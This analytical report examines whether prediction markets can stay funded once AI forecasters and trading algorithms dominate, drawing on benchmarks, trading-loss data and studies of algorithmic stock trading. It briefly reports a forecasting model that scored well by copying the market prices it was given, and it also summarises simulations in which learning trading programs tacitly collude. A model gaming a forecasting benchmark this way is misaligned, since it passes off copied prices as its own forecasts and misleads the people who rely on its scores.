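The basic models would have done better if they had repeated the market price instead of adjusting it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The market had a small advantage because the benchmark uses its price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price given in the question. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and both beat it when tested on their own. Testing them this way is reasonable because other people had already singled them out.

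Cassi's margin was 0.022 on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the result. If Cassi's probabilities were exactly right, prices would typically have been about 15 cents from fair value, easily enough to cover fees. But Cassi could not have traded for real money on most of these platforms, because Metaculus and RAND's forecasting site only collect forecasts and Manifold uses play money. Polymarket is the only one that uses real money, and its prices are presumably harder to beat.

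Vaticinus Research, a developer of forecasting systems, measured how much a market price improves when combined with a model's forecast. Its paper, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), covers 370,972 forecasts by general models, from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 families. Adding a model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1% of its value, for example from 60% to 60.06%. Newer models did no better than old ones. Adding the superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, for example from 60% to 65.6%, though this result comes from a single set of questions from 2024. Systems that do their own research seemed to add slightly more than the general models, but the evidence for this was fragile.

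Some systems may also score well by copying market prices. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, questions whether the top systems forecast independently. According to Dominus, it found one model whose answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the model had been given. A program that copies prices can rank highly in a tournament but will earn nothing as a trader.

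### Where better forecasts would change who wins

Speed matters more than forecasting on contracts that settle within minutes. When Alexander tried a system from the startup FutureSearch, it took five minutes to consult 212 sources. On a 15-minute Bitcoin contract, faster programs would have taken any mispriced offer long before the system finished.

Long-dated contracts give a slow forecaster time, but they also tie up money. A contract that costs 60 cents but is worth 65 returns about 8% on average, which is excellent over a week and poor over two years. Small pricing errors can therefore persist because nobody finds them worth correcting, so a forecaster needs to find large ones. Recent tournaments provide little evidence about whether AI can do this. According to Metaculus, every question in the spring 2026 contest was due to resolve between January and May.

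Obscure contracts are more promising because the main obstacle there is the cost of research. FutureSearch's forecast cost $8, while Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars. Kyle's formula implies that the cheaper forecast needs far less noise trading to cover its cost. An automated forecaster could therefore be the only informed trader in markets too small to interest a professional, although its profits there would also be small.

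Contracts created on request have no earlier price to copy and often no related market to consult, so somebody has to produce the first estimate. Alexander asked FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It put the chance at 7%, Preseen's system at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster at 5% to 10%. Their agreement doesn't prove they are accurate, particularly if all three relied on the same published research. The basic models' score of 51.5 without a price suggests that some programs have little to offer without other people's estimates to draw on. Specialised systems will probably do better, but Alexander says researchers still need to measure their performance on less traditional questions.

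An automated forecaster might also earn more as part of a market-making program than by trading on its own. Suppose makers bid 48 cents for YES and offer it at 52, and a forecaster correctly estimates that it is worth 53. A taker who buys at 52 pays 53.75 cents including Kalshi's general fee, and so loses money on average. A maker with the same forecast can raise its bid to 51 and its offer to 55, and so avoid losing an average of one cent on each contract it sells at 52. Small improvements in accuracy are therefore worth more to makers, who already collect most of the profits.

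The current winners on Polymarket are mostly accounts that get good prices, and there is little evidence that they forecast better than everyone else. Premise 3 is more plausible if it means that the programs already posting most of the offers will add good forecasts, rather than that independent AI forecasters will replace those programs. Independent forecasters who trade as takers would first win money from makers, who would then have to widen their spreads for everyone. Market-making programs with good forecasts would mainly take business from human makers, while casual takers would keep losing to whoever posts the offers.

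## Whether losing traders leave

Casual takers can keep funding a market that machines dominate as long as they keep trading and losing. Premise 4 is that they won't. They might lose faster to stronger opponents, or more slowly because makers compete with each other. Some may quit once they learn that they lose, and newcomers may or may not replace them. Others may let software trade for them. Not all of these changes would reduce funding.

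### How long a deposit lasts

Imagine an exchange where 1,000 newcomers arrive every week. Each deposits $500 and bets $50 a week until the money is gone. At an average loss of 2% of the amount bet, a customer loses $1 a week and lasts 500 weeks. Eventually as many customers run out of money each week as arrive, and the market settles at these levels:

| Loss rate | Weeks a customer lasts | Customers | Weekly bets | Weekly losses | Exchange receives | Winners receive |
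|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 500,000 | $25 million | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 8% | 125 | 125,000 | $6.25 million | $500,000 | $62,500 | $437,500 |
| 16% | 62.5 | 62,500 | $3.125 million | $500,000 | $31,250 | $468,750 |

The last two columns assume that fees take 1% of bets and are part of the loss rate.

Weekly losses are the same in every row because 1,000 people join each week and each eventually loses $500. The loss rate only determines how long that takes. If it rises from 2% to 16%, the exchange has an eighth of the customers and collects an eighth of the fees, while the winning traders receive nearly twice as much. Funding therefore depends on new deposits, and fast losses threaten the exchange more than the forecasters.

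The market can take years to settle, though. If better programs raise the loss rate from 2% to 8%, the 500,000 existing customers together lose $2 million a week. Their weekly losses then fall by $12,000 each week as they run out of money, returning to $500,000 after 125 weeks. For more than two years, the winners make unusually high profits by using up old deposits, so a boom in profits doesn't prove that a market can last.

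A fall in the loss rate has the opposite effect. If competing market makers narrow their spreads, as algorithms did on stock exchanges, and losses drop from 8% to 2%, the 125,000 customers lose $125,000 a week instead of $500,000. Weekly funding then rises by $750 each week as customers accumulate. It takes almost ten years to return to $500,000, which is longer than most forecasting businesses could wait.

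### When faster losses reduce funding

Some traders quit before they run out of money. If everybody quit after a year, whatever their results, weekly losses would settle at $52,000 with a 2% loss rate, $208,000 with 8% and $416,000 with 16%. Faster losses would then increase funding. Each newcomer contributes their weekly stake times the loss rate times the number of weeks they stay. If stakes don't change, doubling the loss rate reduces funding only if it cuts the average stay by more than half.

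Customers might respond that strongly if they set themselves a limit. But if the limit is in dollars, the loss rate doesn't affect funding. If everyone stops after losing $250 and withdraws the rest, funding is $250,000 a week in all three rows. Funding also falls if bad experiences put off newcomers. If only 600 people a week sign up and all of them play until they are broke, they lose a total of $300,000 a week.

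Luck makes it hard for traders to notice their loss rate. After 52 weekly even-money bets of $50, about 39% of people with a 2% loss rate will be ahead, as will 24% of those with an 8% rate and 10% of those with a 16% rate. Traders may therefore reasonably blame a losing year on bad luck or mistake a winning one for skill.

The model also leaves out people who top up their accounts. A fan who sets aside $100 a month for betting and usually loses it all contributes the same amount whether the money lasts three days or three weeks. But losing it in three days may be less fun, and a fan who feels shortchanged can spend the money elsewhere. The model cannot show how sensitive people are to losing faster, so the best evidence comes from markets where people have lost money for years.

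### Taiwan's day traders

*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean, 2009) used the Taiwan stock exchange's complete trading records for 1995 to 1999, which let researchers follow individual traders. Trading cost individuals 3.8 percentage points of return a year, or 2.2% of Taiwan's GDP in total. About two-thirds of that cost was commissions and taxes. Almost all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, those priced to trade quickly, much as takers lose on Kalshi.

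Day traders, who buy and sell the same share within a day, are a closer comparison. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (2014) found that fewer than 1% of them could reliably make money after fees. *Learning, Fast or Slow* (2020) tested whether the rest were trading to find out how good they were. Unprofitable day traders were more likely to quit than profitable ones, so some learning took place. But traders with a history of losses still produced 74% of day-trading volume, and 97% of day traders could expect to lose money.

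Slow feedback can't explain why some losing day traders persist, because they know the result of every trade by the close. Fudenberg and Levine's theory, in which people learn from their results until trade dies out, seems correct about the direction of change but not its speed. In earlier work on Taiwanese records, Barber, Lee and Odean found that nearly 40% of day traders stopped within a month and only 7% were still day trading after five years. A market can therefore lose most of its new customers and still get most of its volume from people who keep trading despite their losses.

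Other entertainment may draw gamblers away more effectively than a bad year does. In *Do Individual Investors Treat Trading as a Fun and Exciting Gambling Activity?*, Gao and Lin (2015) found that trading in the shares individuals preferred fell by about 5% to 9% on days when Taiwan's lottery had an unusually large jackpot.

### Algorithms and individuals in India

India is a better test of what happens when algorithms make most of the profits. In September 2024, the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), published a study of trading in equity futures and options, where gains and losses also add up to zero before costs. In the year to March 2024, firms trading with their own money made gross profits of ₹330 billion (about $4 billion) and foreign investors made ₹280 billion. Individuals and other small participants lost ₹610 billion. Algorithmic trading produced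 96% of the trading firms' profits and 97% of the foreign investors'.

Over the three years that SEBI studied, 93% of individual traders lost money, but more than three-quarters of those who lost money in consecutive years kept trading. The number of individuals trading also nearly doubled in two years, to about 9.6 million.

SEBI's follow-up study, published in July 2025, found that individuals' net losses including costs grew by 41% in the next financial year, to ₹1,056 billion. From December 2024 to May 2025, 20% fewer individuals traded than a year earlier, though still 24% more than two years earlier. This decline is weak evidence that losses drove people away, because from November 2024 SEBI had raised the minimum contract size and restricted the weekly options that small traders favoured, and Indian share prices had also fallen since September.

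The Indian figures suggest that casual traders do not leave as soon as algorithms take the profits. They do not rule out a slower decline, because a market that millions of people are still joining looks healthy even if each newcomer loses money faster than the last.

### Why poker sites and bookmakers restrict winners

Online poker has faced the same problem for longer. Winners' profits come from losers, and the site takes a cut called the rake. In 2019 a program called Pluribus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Computing its core strategy would have cost less than $150 at cloud prices. Online poker survived, but the sites took steps to protect weak players.

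The site partypoker announced in 2019 that it had closed 277 accounts it identified as bots and confiscated about $735,000 to compensate other players. That June it also stopped customers from downloading records of their hands and made everyone choose a new screen name, to make it harder for professionals to track weak opponents. PokerStars, a larger rival, had cut rewards for its busiest players in 2016 to spend more on recreational ones.

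These measures show that the operators were worried, but not that losing players leave. In the deposit model, an operator has good reason to slow losses even if nobody quits early, because players pay more rake when their money lasts longer. Some players also stay in games they distrust. Martin (2026), in *WTF Is Going On*, recalls from his time as a poker player that losing gamblers at the table insisted that online sites were rigged and, when he asked how they knew, said they had played on those sites for years.

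Bookmakers deal with skilled customers more directly, by restricting their bets. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the Bookies with Their Own Numbers*, bet $50 at a time on football whenever one bookmaker's odds were well above the average of the others. They made $957.50 from 265 bets before bookmakers severely limited their accounts. A simple program could follow the same strategy, and bookmakers have to stop it because they pay the winnings themselves.

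An exchange earns fees from both winners and losers. Burch (2026), in *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?*, notes that sportsbooks limit automated betting, whereas prediction markets routinely provide connections for it. Burch, who works for an investment firm, argues that this will hurt the exchanges because people who consistently lose are less likely to keep playing. One reason for doubt, from the same report, is that American sportsbooks kept about 10% of the $167 billion that customers bet in 2025, and those customers keep coming back.

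Bettors can tolerate such a margin because most do not compare prices. Gouker and Ramsey (2026), in *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing*, argue that marketing, bonuses and a pleasant app have mattered more than price in online betting. Betfair, the British exchange where customers bet against each other, has good prices but a relatively small market share. DraftKings and FanDuel dominate American betting, though they don't usually offer the best odds. If casual traders barely notice prices, they will not leave over a somewhat worse one, and better prices will not attract many more of them.

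An exchange that thinks its winners take too much can charge them more, as Betfair has done. In 2008 it introduced a premium charge for consistently profitable customers. Someone who had made £1,000 before charges and paid £50 in commission could owe another £150, bringing the total to 20% of the profit. In 2011 Betfair raised the rate to as much as 60% for some customers with lifetime profits above £250,000. In January 2025 it replaced the charge with an "Expert Fee" of 20% of profits between £25,000 and £100,000 over 52 weeks and 40% of anything above that, less the commission already paid.

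Such a charge gives the exchange money to recruit more casual customers, but it also reduces the reward for research. In Kyle's model, a 40% charge on profits would raise the noise trading needed to pay for a $5 forecast from 50 contracts to 83. An exchange trying to keep its losing traders could therefore make its prices less accurate, even if no casual traders left.

### What the record volumes leave out

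Total trading volume shows no sign that losing traders are leaving prediction markets. The crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, a16z crypto, counted $123.6 billion of trading in October 2026. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture firm and an investor in Kalshi. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports that this was 58% more than in September and more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

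The figure is notional volume, which counts every contract at the dollar it could pay instead of the price the buyer paid. A fan who spends $10 on a parlay at 10 cents a contract adds $100 to it. Buyers paid $22.7 billion in October, up only 25%. Dividing that by notional volume gives an average price of about 18 cents a contract, down from about 23 cents in September. Much of the record therefore reflects a shift to cheaper contracts.

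Parlays are the most likely reason, since they are usually cheap. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that they accounted for about $68 billion, or 48%, of Kalshi's $142 billion volume in the third quarter. Burch put the share at 20% to 25% in July. Notional volume exaggerates how much money people spend on parlays, and on sports generally. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026) reports a 59% share for American football on 13 September, but cautions that this figure measures potential payouts.

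Totals for the two big exchanges can also mix units. Burch explains that Kalshi reports contracts at face value while Polymarket reports the price paid, so a contract bought for 40 cents counts as $1 on Kalshi and 40 cents on Polymarket. Burch also cites a Columbia University estimate that about 25% of Polymarket's past volume was wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy.

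Fees are a better guide to funding than even an accurate count of cash, which would include the same money each time a trader reused it. Someone who buys $50 of contracts, sells them for $49 and does this ten times has paid $500 and lost only $10. Exchanges collected $647 million in fees in October, according to Basis Desk, or 2.9% of the cash paid. Traders' gains and losses cancel out before fees, so on a month's trading like October's, the losers must together lose that amount plus whatever the winners make, apart from any bonuses the losers receive.

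Open interest measures the contracts that traders still hold. In *Prediction markets just hit $10B in their biggest week ever*, Holloway and Hackett put it at a record $1.48 billion in mid-June, about six times its level a year earlier. It had reached $3.1 billion by October. They treat the growth as a sign that more traders are staying, but it could equally come from newcomers or from professional firms holding larger positions. None of these statistics includes new deposits, which matter most in the model.

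Elections are a useful check on whether interest lasts beyond sports. Trading on the 2026 midterms came to $2.7 billion, far below the $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections, as Radde (2026) reports in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* for the Pew Research Center. But nearly $8 billion of the 2024 total was on the presidential race, and there was no such race in 2026:

| Trading volume, $ million | 2024 elections | 2026 elections |
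|---|---|---|
| President | 7,962 | 0 |
| Congress | 379 | 1,872 |
| Governors | 4 | 638 |
| Other | 112 | 181 |
| Total without president | 496 | 2,692 |

Excluding the presidency, trading grew more than fivefold. The data begin in July 2024, so they miss some early trading on that year's races, but probably not enough to explain the growth. Traders had already put $3.1 billion into contracts on the 2028 elections.

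This weakens one of Martin's arguments, that few gamblers will want to bet on a particular congressional race once the novelty wears off. But the money is still spread very unevenly. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) found that Kalshi's 2024 prices beat poll-based forecasts for the presidency, the battleground states and the Senate, but not for a set of 24 House districts, which drew less than $250,000 of trading in total. In those districts, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 on the Brier scale, where lower is better, and Kalshi scored 0.241. Kalshi had opened those contracts only six days before the election, so thin trading may not have been the only problem.

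### Newcomers and people who stay

Many new customers leave quickly. According to *After the World Cup*, a report by the app-tracking company Apptopia, 11% of people who downloaded Kalshi during the 2026 World Cup were still active two weeks later, compared with 30% for DraftKings and 22% for FanDuel. Kalshi still kept the larger number of newcomers because it had attracted so many.

Two weeks is too short for most people to discover that they lose on average. Some probably came for one tournament and stopped when it ended, and Apptopia notes that they may return for the next. Open interest also fell after the final, even though July was a record month at $50.6 billion of trading, according to The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026). a16z reports that Kalshi's founders claim politics, entertainment and other subjects retain trading volume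 better than sports do, but the founders have an interest in persuading investors that the company can outgrow sports.

So far, Kalshi has found plenty of replacements for traders who leave. Apptopia found that 79% of Kalshi's users in July did not use sportsbook apps, so most were not regular online sports bettors who had switched. Among DraftKings customers who installed Kalshi in June, use of DraftKings fell by 18% but total betting activity rose by almost 16%, so Kalshi was bringing in new activity from both groups.

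Recruiting at this pace depends on advertising, and some of it has been misleading. Polymarket paid people to make videos of winning bets on imitation trading sites. An investigation described by Burch found that the positions in these videos would have lost more than $166,000 on the real exchange. Polymarket ended the programme in June 2026. If honest advertising recruits fewer people, regulators who require it could reduce funding more than automated traders do.

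*Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) quotes some of the best figures on who loses, which come from the New York City Council and are based on Kalshi data. About 484,000 individual accounts had addresses in the city, which has roughly 8.5 million residents. Between January and November 2026, those accounts lost a total of $52.5 million, or $108 each. Institutions in the city made $340 million, according to a post that Gouker reproduces, and must have won most of it from people elsewhere.

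These figures support premise 2 more directly than anonymous trades can, since they separate individuals from institutions. They also suggest that the typical loss is modest. Many people could lose $108 in ten months without changing their habits, although the average combines winners with people in serious trouble. Customers aged 18 to 20 lost about $175 per account. They held 10.5% of individual accounts and did about 4% of the trading, but took 17% of the losses.

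Estimates of the loss rate vary widely. Using data from Juice Reel, an app for tracking bets, the financial firm Citizens found that customers lost a median of about 7% of the money they wagered in their first 90 days on prediction markets. The median for other gambling was about 1%, according to Rude Vulture. Kalshi disputes the findings but did not publish its own figures. People who track their bets may not be typical, and the 1% is a median across accounts, so it can be far below the 10% of all stakes that sportsbooks keep. If the comparison is roughly right, higher losses have not stopped prediction markets from growing.

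Most losing traders seem to know that they have lost. *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (Scripps News, 2026) reports a survey in which almost 80% of users said so. Some keep trading because they cannot stop. *He was banned by betting sites, and filed for bankruptcy* (Allyn, 2026) describes a man who relapsed on Kalshi, and experts who see prediction markets as a common outlet for gambling addicts. Such traders may be the least likely to leave when prices get worse, so a market could keep its funding while doing more harm to the people who provide it.

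Records that follow the same people over time would be the best test of premise 4. Crane and Strumpf had anonymised customer data from Kalshi's first month of election trading in 2024, and found that accounts with a single trade earned the lowest returns and those with more than 5,000 trades the highest. This is weak evidence that losers quit and winners stay, because single-trade customers put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, so one election result largely explains their losses. Many of them also made their only trade before the result was known, so losing can't explain why they hadn't traded more by then.

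### Delegation in practice

Delegation reduces funding only if the program loses less than its owner did, and the public evidence on that is discouraging.

Most bots on Polymarket lose money, and the six language models that Zhang and colleagues tested lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi in four weeks. At that rate, a $500 account would lose $250 in about 11 weeks. A person who bets $50 a week and loses 8% of it would take 62.5 weeks to lose that much. A program can forecast better than its owner and still lose money faster because it trades far more often.

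Newer models and specialised systems should do better. If 40% of newcomers in the deposit model used software that broke even after fees, the other 60% would lose $300,000 a week, the same as if only 600 people had signed up. The automated accounts would never run out of money, so their number would keep growing, and so would trading. Volume could reach a new record every month while the reward for research fell.

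However, software may stop breaking even once it is widely used. If thousands of customers receive the same forecast, they all try to buy the same side at once, and market makers raise the price or withdraw their offers, which hurts the slowest customers most. A popular program would therefore need to be better than a little-known one to protect its users equally well.

Companies that sell trading agents have good reason to advertise how many customers they have and how often those customers win. Those figures need checking, and even a high win rate does not guarantee a profit. A more useful figure would be the return after fees on all customers' money, including money in accounts that have since closed. Counts of automated accounts are no substitute, because a hobbyist's program and a professional firm's can look the same in the trading records.

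Delegation also appeals more to some losing traders than to others. People who misjudge the odds but trade to make money have good reason to accept help. A fan who wants a stake in tonight's match has less, because a good program would usually recommend not betting. Gouker and Ramsey think that the freedom to trade in and out during an event is one of the main attractions of these exchanges, and customers who hand over their accounts give that up. Sports markets could therefore keep most of their casual money, while contracts on inflation or legislation, where fewer people trade for fun, could lose much of theirs.

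## What algorithmic trading did to stock markets

Until the early 2000s, people handled most share trading. Programs now handle nearly all of it, so the stock market is a partial test of premise 5, that prices get worse once losing traders no longer pay for information. The test is only partial because small investors kept trading, as they did in India after algorithms took most of the profits. But the programs did change how much trading costs and which kinds of information are worth paying for.

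### Cheaper trading

Trading programs are most active in shares that are cheap to trade, so it is hard to tell whether they lower the cost or are used more where it is already low. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used a change at the New York Stock Exchange to separate these explanations. Specialists, the dealers who ran trading in each share, had been updating the displayed best prices by hand. In early 2003 the exchange began automating these updates, starting with some shares and gradually adding the rest. Programs got faster feedback in the shares that had switched and became more active there, so those shares could be compared with the ones that had not yet switched.

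Because the exchange's data did not identify which orders came from programs, Hendershott and colleagues measured algorithmic trading by the number of electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports), adjusted for trading volume. They found that more algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and reduced adverse selection, most clearly for large companies. Prices also moved less through trades and more through makers revising their offers. Automatic quotes may also have helped human traders directly by showing them fresher prices, so algorithmic trading may not explain all of the improvement.

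A maker's loss to an informed taker is the taker's profit, so a fall in adverse selection bears on premise 5, but it has two possible explanations. Makers may have become quicker to cancel outdated offers after public news, which doesn't harm research. Or takers may have been bringing less private information to the market, as the premise predicts. Spreads alone don't show which happened.

### The speed race

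When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, everyone watching knows that funds holding the same shares are now worth more, but some market makers still have offers posted at the old price. The first program to accept one makes a nearly certain profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) estimated that this one kind of trade was worth about $75 million a year.

The economists traced the problem to exchanges processing orders one at a time. Someone has to come first, even if ten firms with identical equipment see the news at the same instant. Market makers widen their spreads to cover their losses from these races, and other traders pay for it. The economists proposed collecting orders over a short interval and matching them together in an auction, so that arriving slightly earlier gains nothing.

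Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, measured how much all such races cost. They obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. Ordinary trading records leave out failed orders, but the economists could see from these messages who had tried to accept or cancel an offer too late. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same offer at almost the same moment and only some succeeded.

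The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next participant by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Winners made only about £2 per race on average, but races accounted for 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races. Those firms took about 80% of the offers taken in races but had posted only 42% of them, so the other traders were mostly on the losing side.

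Aquilina and colleagues put the cost for trades outside the races at 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about 53p on a £10,000 trade. They estimated that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper. Winning the races in share trading was worth roughly $5 billion a year worldwide.

Little of the money won in speed races pays for research. A forecaster who works out that a company is in trouble adds new information to the price, whereas the winner of a race uses a fact that the losers also have and would have traded on a few microseconds later. The profit goes to microwave links, faster hardware and the people who build them. Polymarket's short-term Bitcoin contracts invite the same kind of race. If being fast pays better than being well informed, a prediction market could keep all its losing traders and still have less money for research.

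### Fast use of news and new research

Fast traders make prices somewhat more accurate. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) studied 120 stocks on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009. Nasdaq had marked the trades of 26 high-frequency trading firms, which trade very often and hold positions only briefly. The economists used a model to split each price movement into a lasting part and a temporary part, interpreting the first as information and the second as error.

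The fast firms tended to buy before lasting price rises, sell before lasting falls and trade against temporary pricing errors. In the shares of large companies, $10,000 of unexpected net buying by these firms went with a lasting rise of 0.21 basis points. They traded this way as takers, accepting prices others had posted, but when they posted prices themselves, as makers, they lost money to better-informed traders, at least before counting the rebates Nasdaq paid them.

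Brogaard and colleagues found that the fast firms could predict price changes only three or four seconds ahead, partly from public information such as economic announcements and the balance of orders in the book. The orders of slower takers predicted prices for eight or nine seconds. The study can't show how everyone else would have traded without the fast firms.

*Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller, 2018) looked at a longer period, the month before companies report their earnings. If investors are doing research, the price should start moving in the right direction before the report. For example, if a share rises from $100 to $104 during that month and then to $110 after the report, investors found 40% of the news early.

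Weller used 54,879 observations, each covering one share in one quarter. When algorithmic trading was one standard deviation higher, prices before the report contained 9% to 13% less information. In the example, a 10% reduction would leave the share at $103.60 instead of $104.

Trading programs can discourage research by detecting the investors who do it. An investor who has found something usually buys a little at a time. If market makers' programs detect this pattern, they raise their prices, and the investor pays more for the remaining shares. Programs can also discourage research by identifying casual traders. In Kyle's model, if market makers could identify enough casual orders to halve the remaining noise, a forecast would earn half as much. Casual traders' total losses, which fund the research, would also halve, even if none of them left or bet less.

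Algorithmic trading might also be heavier in shares that attract less research for some other reason. Lee and Watts addressed this in *Tick Size Tolls* with an experiment in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission randomly chose shares and raised the minimum amount by which their prices could change. Algorithmic trading in those shares fell. Their prices then reflected more of the information in the next earnings report before it came out, and more people visited the Commission's website beforehand to read the companies' filings. Prices and trading volumes also reacted less to the reports. The larger minimum changed other aspects of trading too, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of algorithmic trading, but it supports Weller's explanation.

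A market can react quickly to news even when its traders do weak research. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, found that share prices almost always jump when a company announces its earnings, even though most announcements come after the main exchanges close. The jumps also make sudden moves in other companies' shares more likely. An immediate jump means that traders used the news quickly, but also that the price did not fully reflect it beforehand. Some of that news may have been impossible for outsiders to discover.

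The two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose research would have put the $110 share at $104 for the 20 trading days before the report, but trading programs discourage some of that research and the price stays at $102. The programs also cut the market's reaction time to the report from ten minutes to almost nothing. The lost research adds $2 of error for 130 trading hours, while the faster reaction removes at most $8 of error for ten minutes. Averaged over time, the added error is about 200 times the error removed.

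Speed is worth even less on many event contracts. Once the government has published the inflation figure, a contract on that figure is worth either nothing or a dollar, so only the prices from before the announcement help outsiders. Weller's result is therefore a better guide to premise 5 than the findings on fast traders. It supports the premise, though a loss of around a tenth is far from a collapse.

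Much of the evidence on algorithms concerns programs that react to orders, prices and public announcements. But an automated forecaster that reads company filings or collects shop prices before an inflation report does its own research, and may add more information than it discourages others from finding.

### Programs that learn not to compete

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found an exception to the rule that more forecasting programs normally mean more competition and better prices. In simulations based on Kyle's model, they replaced the single insider with several programs, gave each one the asset's value and had them trade it repeatedly. Each program kept a table of the estimated profit from each possible trade in each situation. It began by trying trades at random, updated the table after every result and gradually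 settled on the trades that had worked best.

Informed traders who compete buy heavily when the price is too low, which pushes it up and reduces their profits. A cartel would buy less. The programs learned to buy less too, although they could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. In 1,000 simulations of one low-noise market, their profits averaged about 10% above the competitive level, three-quarters of the way to what a perfect cartel would have earned.

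When noise was low and many other investors ignored information, the programs deterred each other from trading aggressively. A large price movement usually meant that one of them had done so. The others then punished it by trading aggressively too, which reduced every program's profits for a round or two. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, this punishment stopped and the extra profit disappeared.

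When noise was high, the programs traded too cautiously by mistake. If an aggressive trade coincided with unlucky orders from noise traders and lost a lot of money, the program stopped trying such trades and never learned that they paid well on average. Lucky results did not cause the opposite error, because the program repeated those trades and learned their average profit. The economists call the punishment scheme "artificial intelligence" and the mistaken caution "artificial stupidity", and both make prices less informative.

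Kyle's formula gives an idea of the damage collusion could do. With uncertainty of 20 cents about a contract's value and noise trading of 1,000 contracts, 11 competing forecasters earn about $55 between them, and the price reflects 92% of what they know. If they colluded perfectly, they would earn $100 and the price would reflect only half of what they know. More funding therefore does not guarantee more accuracy, since casual traders, whose losses fund these profits, would lose nearly twice as much while prices became less accurate.

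Real markets may not behave like this. Every program in the simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues think this helps collusion but isn't essential to it. A newcomer that had not learned to hold back could take much of the extra profit. Programs also need many similar rounds to learn by trial and error, which they would get from Bitcoin contracts that restart every 15 minutes but not from a Senate race.

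In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because the programs made no agreement and did not intend to do wrong. This is a serious point about who should be liable, but what the behavior is called does not change its effect on prices.

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a follow-up study with programs that could plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, the programs bought together until its price went too high, then sold at the expense of traders who follow trends. Goldstein argues that such experiments are a good guide to real markets because programs behave the same way in both settings. That is too optimistic, because a program that learns from its surroundings may learn to behave differently against other kinds of rivals. But Goldstein doesn't expect machines to displace people entirely, since human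 traders may have sources of information that algorithms lack, which would preserve some human research as long as it is still profitable.

### Why event contracts may fare worse than shares

Shareholders can lose to fast traders and still make money, because the companies they own can earn profits. In the London data, buying a share and immediately selling it cost an average of about 3 basis points, which someone who holds shares for ten years will hardly notice. Casual takers of Kalshi's single-name contracts lost about 5% of their stake to makers, before fees, and had no company profits to offset the loss. So even if small investors tolerated algorithms, bettors may not.

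Brokers also protect small investors from some of the competition. In the United States, they send many small orders to trading firms that fill them away from the exchange, often at slightly better prices. The firms can afford these prices because small investors rarely know anything that would cost the firms money. On Kalshi's order book, a fan's order can meet the same offers as an insider's, so the fan helps pay for the market maker's losses to the insider.

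A dealer that ends up with too many shares in one bank can hedge by selling shares in another, or futures on the whole market, until it finds a buyer. There is no similar way to hedge a prediction market bet on which words an executive will use. Market makers who can't hedge have to charge for the risk, so automation may narrow spreads less on those contracts than it did on shares.

Slow market makers are also more vulnerable with event contracts, because the price can jump straight to its final value. The average London race was worth a little over half of the smallest price step, but a maker who is offering YES at 60 cents when the event becomes certain can lose 40 cents on every contract. The safest response is to cancel all offers before scheduled news, which leaves bettors with nobody to trade with when many of them most want to trade.

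### When news breaks

The displayed spread may be a poor guide to what slow takers pay. Suppose YES is worth 50 cents and a bettor sends an order to buy at up to 52. News arrives just before the order. If the news is good and YES is now worth 80 cents, faster programs have already taken the offers at 52 and the bettor gets nothing. If the news is bad and YES is now worth 20 cents, the order fills immediately against any old offer that remains. If none remains, the order may stay on the book as a bid, and a fast program can sell to it at 52. Either way, the bettor loses 32 cents a contract, and a spread of 2 cents instead of 4 would have made little difference.

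Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, built a simulation of this problem with 320 invented markets. It compares markets that have little institutional support with markets that have at least two of three kinds: official market makers, rewards for posting offers, and heavy automated trading. The average displayed spread was 6.93 cents with little support and 5.95 cents with more. The benefits varied by trader and by whether there was news:

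| Simulated trading cost, with little support → with more | Quiet periods | When news breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Small, slow taker | 6.92 → 6.58 | 11.16 → 11.47 |
| Small, fast taker | 6.82 → 5.96 | 10.86 → 10.61 |
| Large trader with hedges | 6.27 → 4.91 | 10.29 → 9.35 |
| Informed trader | 6.66 → 5.12 | 10.36 → 8.94 |

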